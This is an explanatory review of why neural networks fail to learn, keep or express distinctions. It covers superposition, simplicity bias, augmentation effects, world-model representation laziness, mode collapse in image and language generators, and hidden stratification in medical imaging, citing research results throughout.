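A language model is trained on a single loss, so the loss curve does not show when the model is learning a particular concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, developed a measure called Concept Energy to show this. They applied it to 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and how common a token is, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

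For each concept, Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe and recorded which directions in the activations it relied on. They then measured how much of the gradient of the next-token loss lay in those directions. In the smaller model, the part-of-speech probe used 15 of 1,024 directions, and 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the probe's directions captured 6%, about four times as much, the score would be about 2, because the scale is a base-2 logarithm. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a similar probe trained on random labels.

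For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts in the larger model, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the first peak with the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

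About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so learning is not always confined to a single early burst, and the loss can act on a concept again after a probe's score has levelled off. Changes in behaviour can also come later than changes in the probe's score. In a test of subject–verb agreement on the smaller model, the energy peak and the steepest rise in the probe's score both came at around step 300 to 360, but the model's grammatical judgements improved fastest at around step 1,400.

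One concept measures how much more often three tokens occur together than chance would predict. In the larger model, its energy stayed close to zero throughout. Persistently low energy could mean that learning a concept barely lowers the loss, or that the probe found the wrong directions. Wang and colleagues warn that high energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. They studied only two sizes of one model family.

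### The network has too little room

A network with fewer dimensions than useful features has to drop some of them or store several in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each feature has a sparsity S, the probability that it is zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance I, which sets how much errors in that feature count towards the loss. The network computes

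h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has fewer dimensions than x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, the number it kept depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important feature. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

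The case of two features and one dimension can be worked out by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that each feature is active, and let the features have importance 1 and I. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs that feature's average value, the expected loss is the feature's importance times its variance, I(p/3 − p²/4).

The network could also store both features with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. A positive h then stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second. The network reconstructs either feature perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active they partly cancel, which gives an expected loss of (1 + I)p²/6.

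| How often each feature is active | Loss from dropping the second, I = 0.1 | Loss from sharing the dimension, I = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
| 5% of the time | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing one dimension between them is better only when each is active less than 16% of the time. If they are equally important, the limit rises to 57%. If the second is much more important and both are common, the network represents only the second. Elhage and colleagues found sharp switches between these outcomes both in their calculations and in trained networks.

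Sharing a dimension also gives some different inputs the same representation. If both features have the value 0.5, then h = 0, just as when neither feature is present. This rarely matters when the features are sparse, because they are seldom active together.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the theory to equally important features that may differ in how often they are active. It describes an intermediate phase in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. The sharp switches may be less general than the trade-off itself. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined models that divide their work among several subnetworks and mostly found no clear switches.

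Limited capacity probably explains why a model loses many rare, specific features better than it explains why a model loses one general variable. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large driving model could easily fit another direction for the side of the road. A small model trained on thousands of kinds of scene has less spare capacity, and a generative model must also divide its capacity between different kinds of output.

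### An easier cue already works

A network may also fail to learn a distinction because a simpler feature predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020), every feature in the training data predicted the label perfectly, but some required more complex decision boundaries than others. The trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues scrambled that feature in the test data, performance fell to chance. Scrambling all the other features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

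In another experiment, networks learned to distinguish two classes of paired pictures. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Using larger networks or several standard remedies did not change this.

These results do not show whether the networks encoded the vehicle. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest components in networks' spectra on the same task and reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph. The distinction between cars and trucks may therefore be present but overshadowed by the digit. If so, a new final layer could recover it.

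One explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from a training example shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. For two classes, it is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the score in favour of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.0025 at m = 6. If an easy feature has already raised m to 6, any other feature in that example receives a gradient about 200 times weaker than at the start.

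Suppose a driving model trains on French and British roads, and 98% of the clips show other traffic. In those clips, the model can choose the correct side by following the traffic. Once it does this confidently, most of the remaining training signal for learning which side each country drives on comes from the 2% of clips that show empty roads.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. It also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's scores. This keeps the scores moderate, so the training examples continue to provide a gradient for other features.

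In one test, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, while spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum set by label errors. The network with spectral decoupling had learned both the colour cue and the shapes of the digits, and it did as badly as the standard network when colour was the only cue.

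In another test, the task was to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of people rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains needed careful tuning, and in the digit test the researchers chose the settings with access to the test conditions, which engineers would not normally have.

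More data can also move a network beyond a simple cue, but only if the cue is sometimes wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the information needed to correct its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits plus 0.10 bits per example to correct its errors, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.01 per example. The complex rule gives the shorter total description after 900/0.09 = 10,000 examples. If the simple rule made no errors, its description would stay shorter however much data there was. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks followed the predicted sequence from simple to complex rules.

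*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise finds that complex features keep some influence when the simple cue works only for certain subgroups. It cites earlier work in which researchers took networks that relied on misleading cues and recovered the relevant features by retraining the last layer on suitable data. Shah and colleagues' results are an extreme case because their simple features were always right.

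### Training rewards the model for ignoring it

Engineers often create extra training images by altering the ones they have, which is called augmentation. One of the most common methods is to mirror an image and keep its label. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method assumes an image and its mirror image are equally likely to occur. The assumption does little harm for most labels, such as "beagle", because the mirrored image still shows the same thing.

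A mirrored French street looks much like a British one, apart from the backwards lettering. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of French and British photographs to tell left-hand from right-hand traffic. If they mirror half of the images at random and leave the labels unchanged, a scene with cars on the left is as likely to be labelled "right" as "left". A classifier that used only the arrangement of the traffic could then do no better than 50%. If the engineers also swapped the labels of the mirrored images, those images would help teach the distinction.

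To measure how much information mirroring destroys, Lin and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a photograph had been flipped. On Instagram photographs of people, a network was 92% accurate, partly because it detected traces of image compression near the edges. With random cropping, which reduced this problem, accuracy was 80%, and 74% on photographs without text. The network used cues such as which wrist a watch was on and which way a shirt buttoned. On more varied photographs from Flickr, the networks trained with cropping scored only 55–59%, so flips are much harder to detect in images generally. The study did not test road scenes.

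Augmentation has a more direct effect in self-supervised contrastive learning, because the network learns to match altered copies of the same image. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with rotation. They trained networks on images from 100 ImageNet classes, froze them, and trained linear classifiers to identify either the object or the image's rotation from four possible angles.

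| Training method | Accuracy on rotation | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive training | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| With random rotation added | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| With rotation and separate output spaces | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation made the networks much worse at recognising it, though their accuracy stayed well above the 25% expected by chance. The last row uses LooC, a method from Xiao and colleagues that gives the network several output spaces. In one, copies of an image match only if they have the same rotation, so the shared layers have to retain information about rotation, even though other spaces still train the network to ignore it.

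LooC as tested would not preserve the distinction between driving on the left and driving on the right, because Xiao and colleagues also used mirror flips and did not give them a separate space. Engineers who needed to preserve left and right would have to add a space for flips or stop flipping the images.

The best choice of augmentation depends on the later task. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that random colour changes help with most ImageNet categories but hurt with flowers, while rotation has the opposite effect. *Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether augmentation is meant to make a network ignore the altered property. Engineers could make a network ignore colour by converting every image to greyscale, but they usually don't, because many tasks need colour. Augmentation can therefore weaken a distinction without erasing it, as the 43.3%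 for rotation suggests.

### The representation varies but leaves out what planning needs

Some driving and robotics systems use a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. In one common design, an encoder turns each video frame into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. Training on prediction error alone can cause representation collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector because identical vectors are trivial to predict. LeWorldModel, a recent system of this kind, avoids collapse by also requiring the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

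Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* that the vectors can spread out and still omit essential information. They call this physical representation laziness. Their example is a simple video environment in which a white ball bounces by itself and a red ball moves only when the planner pushes it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

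Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of frames to check whether the vectors were farther apart when a ball's positions were farther apart. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball. This explains why planning fails. The planner tries out sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal's vector. If the vectors barely reflect where the red ball is, the planner cannot distinguish a good sequence from a bad one.

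To fix this, Zhu and colleagues add a small network during training that must recover the objects' positions and sizes from the vector. Identical balls have no natural order, so the network's target could not depend on their order. A sum of positions meets that requirement, but it would be the same for balls at 2 and 8 as for balls at 4 and 6, since both pairs add up to 10. Zhu and colleagues instead sum cosines and sines of the positions at several frequencies. With a frequency of 1, the cosines of the two pairs add up to about −0.56 and 0.31. Engineers can remove the extra network after training, so it does not slow the system down.

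The table shows how often planning succeeded over 4 and 8 steps.

| Balls moving by themselves | 4 steps, LeWorldModel | 4 steps, with remedy | 8 steps, LeWorldModel | 8 steps, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 13.0% |

With one white ball, the correlation for the red ball rose from about zero to 0.43, while that for the white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33. Gains were much smaller in four common test environments where LeWorldModel already worked. In Push-T, for example, success rose from 91.2% to 95.2%. In two of the four, planning often succeeded even though distances between vectors were almost uncorrelated with physical positions. A low correlation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the information is missing.

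The remedy requires engineers to know in advance which objects matter. In these experiments the simulator supplied the objects' exact positions, and Zhu and colleagues did not test real environments. For driving, engineers could add a similar target for which side of the road traffic uses, but they would first have to realise the model needed it.

### Signs and remedies

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
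|---|---|---|
| No variation in the data | The training set contains only one side of the distinction | Add enough examples of the other side |
| Slow learning | A probe's score for the distinction is still rising when training ends | Train for longer or include more examples that depend on it |
| Too little capacity | Rare features are missing, but appear in a wider network | Widen the network or give the feature more weight in the loss |
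| An easier cue | Accuracy collapses when the cue is absent or reversed | Add examples where the cue fails, or try spectral decoupling |
| Augmentation | The distinction weakens when engineers add a particular alteration | Drop the alteration, change the labels to match, or use separate output spaces |
| Representation laziness | Vectors vary between scenes but do not track the variable, and planning fails | Train the model to predict the variable as well |

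## How generative models drop categories from their output

An image generator has to select what to draw and draw it well. If its capacity is limited, these tasks affect each other, and a category that is only somewhat rare in the training data can almost disappear from the output.

### How a small imbalance grows

Suppose engineers train a generator to fill in a blank patch that covers a dog in 70% of photographs and a cat in the other 30%. The generator predicts the animal from the surroundings, and it must split its fixed capacity between drawing dogs and drawing cats.

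Let x be the share of capacity spent on dogs. Assume that dogs come out with quality √x and cats with quality √(1−x), so each extra bit of capacity helps less than the one before. A drawing scores its quality if it shows the right animal and zero if it doesn't. If the generator always knew which animal was missing, its average score would be

0.7√x + 0.3√(1−x),

which is highest when x/(1−x) = (0.7/0.3)². That puts 84% of the capacity into dogs, and the qualities are 0.92 for dogs and 0.39 for cats.

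Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a dog or a cat, after accounting for dogs being more common. Drawing a dog scores 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 on average, and drawing a cat scores 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.20, so the generator does better by drawing a dog. At these quality levels, a dog is the better choice whenever its probability is above 30%.

The generator now draws fewer cats, so capacity used for cats helps less often, and the best split moves further towards dogs. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 55 certainly show a dog, 20 are equally likely to show either animal, 20 have a 25% chance of showing a dog, and 5 certainly show a cat. The table shows each step of the process. In the second and third steps, the generator divides its capacity to suit the drawings it got right in the previous step.

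| Step | Capacity for dogs | Quality of dogs | Quality of cats | Draws a dog if its chance is above | Dogs drawn per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 30% | 75 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.96 | 0.29 | 24% | 95 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.07 | 7% | 95 |

Cats make up 30% of the training photographs but 5% of the output. The average score rises from 0.68 to 0.70 as the share of cats falls, so more training of this kind would not reverse the decline. A second generator trained on the first one's pictures would start with training data that is 5% cats.

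A generator can drop a category even when all categories are equally common in its training data. Suppose the data contains equal numbers of dogs, cats and frogs. Capacity used to model fur improves both dogs and cats, but not frogs. The frogs come out worse, so in unclear cases the generator produces a dog or a cat instead.

Similarly, a generator trained on photos with 70% right-hand and 30% left-hand traffic might put cars on the right whenever nothing else in the picture indicated the country.

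The argument depends on how training scores the output. Many generative models learn by giving high probability to the training data. Let π be the chance that the missing animal is a dog, d the probability that the model chooses a dog, and q the probability it gives to the correct picture once it has chosen the right animal. The average loss is then

−π log(d·q_dog) − (1−π) log((1−d)·q_cat).

The logarithms put d and the two qualities in separate terms, so the loss is lowest at d = π no matter how badly the model draws cats. In an evenly balanced photograph, this model should still choose a cat half the time. It drifts towards dogs only if the training method rewards the best single output.

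Rewarding variety also slows the collapse. If training adds T times the entropy of the model's choices to the score, the best probability for each option is proportional to exp(score/T). For the evenly balanced photograph in step 1, the model would draw a dog 99.5% of the time at T = 0.05 but 57% of the time at T = 1.

People who specialise can drift in a similar way. A grant-maker who mostly reads health proposals gets better at judging them, funds a larger share of them, and then trains new staff on the grants she made. But she still knows that animal charities exist and can count the proposals she turned down, whereas a generator trained only on another generator's output has no record of the cats the first one failed to draw.

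### Mode collapse in adversarial networks

Researchers first used the term mode collapse for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise the following value and G to lower it:

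E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. G appears only in the second term, which depends on the images it makes. Nothing in the formula directly penalises G for the real images it never makes.

Suppose a generator G draws perfect dogs and no cats, and 70% of the training images are dogs and the rest are cats. The best possible discriminator gives each image a score of p_data/(p_data + p_G), where p_data is how common the image is in the training data and p_G is how common it is in G's output. A dog scores 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, and a cat scores 1. G would therefore score much higher by drawing a cat than by drawing another dog. But G gets its gradient only from images it has made, which are all dogs, and slightly changing a dog image doesn't turn it into a cat.

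One way to measure mode collapse is to look for duplicates. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator can make N equally likely images, the chance of a duplicate among s of them is roughly 1 − exp(−s²/2N). If half of all samples of 400 images contain a duplicate, N is about 400²/(2 ln 2), or 115,000.

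This estimate assumes that all the images are equally likely. A generator that produces one particular image 10% of the time will repeat it in about 68% of samples of 23, however many other images it can make. So duplicates show that the output is concentrated, but not how many rare images the generator can make. The test also doesn't detect missing categories, so a generator that drew only dogs would pass if it could draw a million different ones.

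*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) compares generated images with real ones using a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with a type of object. The comparison shows which object classes a GAN leaves out, but only among the classes that the segmentation network knows.

### Conceptual blindspots in image models

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison without a fixed list of objects. It looked for concepts in images, such as a plain white background, that a model produces much more or less often than the training data would suggest.

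They took 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. They gave each caption to four image models trained on that collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a separate vision network, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 32,000 concepts. For each concept k, they computed

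δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A value of 0.5 means that the averages match. Bohacek and colleagues counted a concept as suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. For example, if a concept averaged 2.5 in real images and 0.3 in generated ones, the difference would be −2.2 and δ would be about 0.1.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four models had concepts at both extremes, with a longer tail on the suppressed side. Skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

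Some gaps appeared in all four models and others in only some of them. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan when the caption mentioned one, while all four models failed on white documents. Concepts that were rare in the real photographs tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with the capacity argument, although rarity could also cause gaps in other ways.

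Part of the suppression may come from the captions. If a photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only a garden, a model that generates a garden without a feeder has still matched the caption. Bohacek and colleagues trace some of the largest differences between individual images to vague or noisy captions. In the opposite error, some generated images matched the real photograph almost perfectly, apparently because the model had memorised a common template, such as a standard outline of a piece of clothing.

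The method also depends on what DINOv2 encodes. If DINOv2 gave left-hand and right-hand traffic nearly the same representation, an image model could stop drawing left-hand traffic altogether and δ would not change.

### Loss of variety in language models

Developers usually train a base language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally train it to produce answers that people prefer. This last stage rewards good single answers, which is a condition of the capacity argument. Writers now also use "mode collapse" for the loss of variety that follows these later stages of training. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that this loss persists because the typical answer improves and because people can notice the loss only by comparing many answers.

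Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate the answers. They argue that people favour familiar text, so the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters give typical answers extra credit.

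To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain a difference in their helpfulness ratings. They found α = 0.57 when they measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 with another. Other qualities that raters like, such as clear writing, might also correlate with high probability under a base model, so α could reflect more than a preference for familiar text.

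Preference training usually maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the base model. The best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Training therefore raises the base model's probabilities for equally good answers to a power above 1 and rescales them. Suppose the base model tells two equally good jokes, one 70% of the time and the other 30%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.57, the power is 2 and the first joke rises to 84%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the power to 6.7 and the first joke's share to 99.7%.

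Preference training does not explain the whole loss, however. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of a 70-billion-parameter model's poems at each stage of its training. Their score is one minus the average similarity between poems, so a higher score means more variety.

| Stage | Variety, one poem per request | 
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 20.8% |
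| After preference training | 10.8% |

The larger drop, almost 25 points, came before any training on preference data. Fine-tuning on examples does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned model can also be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy. They ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. This kept the variety of the poems at around 30% through the later stages of training, and across their creative-writing tasks it gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

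Much of the gain from verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers with probabilities, may come from asking for a list. People rated how different the jokes in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. Separate requests scored 1.83, a plain list scored 2.93, and a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%.

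### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Artificial Hivemind* whether variety is also shrinking across models. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked chatbots and chose 100 for close study. They sampled 50 answers to each question from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They turned each answer into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

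Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, a two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 answers showed two main groups. Time was a river in the larger group and a weaver in the smaller one.

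*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much these numbers show. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and format.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original reference point suggests.

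The answers did not fall into the two groups either. A language model labelled the metaphors for time in 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. The rest were spread over many rare metaphors. A river also appeared in 80.5% of new answers from 15 other models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

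The rare metaphors show that the models could still produce alternatives. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery spread its answers over many more directions in the vector space, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so part of the added variety may be in the wording.

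Neither study compares the models with people. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and people might choose it often too. Without answers from people, researchers cannot tell whether the models have narrowed the range of ideas or copied a range that was already narrow.

### Missing from the output, present in the model

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how far a model's output can differ from what it has encoded. Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% and 30%.

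GPT-4o could have produced that description by repeating the prompt, so a test with opinion surveys is more informative. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. When they repeated the same question for the same respondent 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the respondent-question pairs tested. They compared the pooled answers with real survey results using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.46, but it fell to 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o directly how the population would answer. The model therefore encoded the minority opinions at least partly, although it rarely gave them when answering as one person.

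In the OLMo-2 family, the average distance from the requested distribution grew with each stage of later training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Additional training on code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. A Qwen base model scored 0.20, its version with extra code training 0.17, and its instruction-tuned version 0.54.

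A 2024 experiment gives more direct evidence for image models, because the researchers could change the model's activations. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which the models had never seen, and used a classifier to check the results.

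With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried steering the same models, which means adding the direction for "blue" to their activations. Separately, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

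The missing step seems to lie between the prompt and the rest of the network. Park and colleagues put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. The earlier versions then responded to ordinary prompts if the fully trained model did, starting from about the point in training when the other methods began to work. Before that point, none of the methods produced small blue circles, so the model itself still lacked the ability.

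Incomplete captions made the gap worse. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. As more captions lost the word, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. With half of the captions incomplete, three of five runs failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000. Captions of British streets rarely mention that the traffic is on the left, so an image model might tie left-hand traffic to British-looking buildings in the same way. A request for left-hand traffic on a French-looking street could then fail even if the model could draw such a street.

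The effect also appeared with photographs of celebrities. After 2 million training steps without any pictures of women in hats, a model still did not draw them from ordinary prompts, but it did when Park and colleagues changed its activations.

These experiments tested new combinations of familiar concepts. The models had seen blue circles and small circles, but not small blue circles. The results therefore give no reason to think that changing the activations could produce a category absent from the training data. They do mean that a list of what a model fails to draw, such as the one Bohacek and colleagues compiled, cannot by itself show which concepts the model lacks. The models in that study failed to draw white documents from a caption, but nobody has shown whether changing their activations would produce them.

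## What goes wrong when a needed distinction is missing

An image generator that has almost stopped drawing cats can still make excellent pictures, so people may take a long time to notice. Missing distinctions can be just as hard to notice in models that classify images or answer questions, because the errors occur on particular kinds of input and may barely affect the average score.

### Good averages that hide a failing group

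A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In CXR14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, treated and untreated cases have the same label, "pneumothorax".

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on these labels. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, so the team could score the network separately on images with and without one.

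The measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. (A weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 would be about 0.91, so the overall figure probably comes from slightly different labels or images.)

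Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Suppose a network detects 76 of 80 cases with drains but only 10 of 20 without them. Its overall detection rate is 86%, but it misses half of the untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled groups and the model does worse on some of them. Here the network had not merged the two groups. When the team clustered the network's last-layer vectors for the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. The network evidently encoded the drain, or something that goes with it, but it seems to have lacked a dependable way to recognise the pneumothorax itself, probably because the drain was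 an easier cue.

Models can also do worse on some groups because those groups are rare, hard to see or badly labelled. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of a less common type. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Poor labels may explain much of that gap, since only 60% of the images with joint disease were labelled "abnormal".

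Each way of finding such groups has a weakness. Experts can list the groups in advance, but they will leave out any they don't think of. They can study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare group may produce too few errors to stand out. Software can cluster the model's vectors and flag those clusters with many errors. This worked for chest drains, but on the bone and joint X-rays the clusters barely differed in how much hardware or joint disease they contained.

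*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore differences that do not affect the label, so a group that matters to doctors may not form a cluster at all. Patient records may not identify such a group either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the details hospitals record do not always match the groups on which models fail.

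### Different images with similar vectors

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Many of them get their visual input from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so CLIP's training does little to make it encode that direction.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looks for pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. It compares CLIP's vectors with those from DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. It calls a pair CLIP-blind if the images' cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For 150 pairs chosen by inspection, it provides questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

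A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would give them a score of about 92% if their errors were independent. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%.

Merging would produce scores below chance. A model that merges the two images in a pair gets one question right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on questions and 0% on pairs.

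The researchers also tested CLIP-style networks directly by having them match pairs of images with short descriptions. The pairs covered nine kinds of visual difference, with 15 pairs for each.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Orientation | Colour and appearance | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14 | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 13.3% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 0.9 billion | 82.0% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 37.8% |
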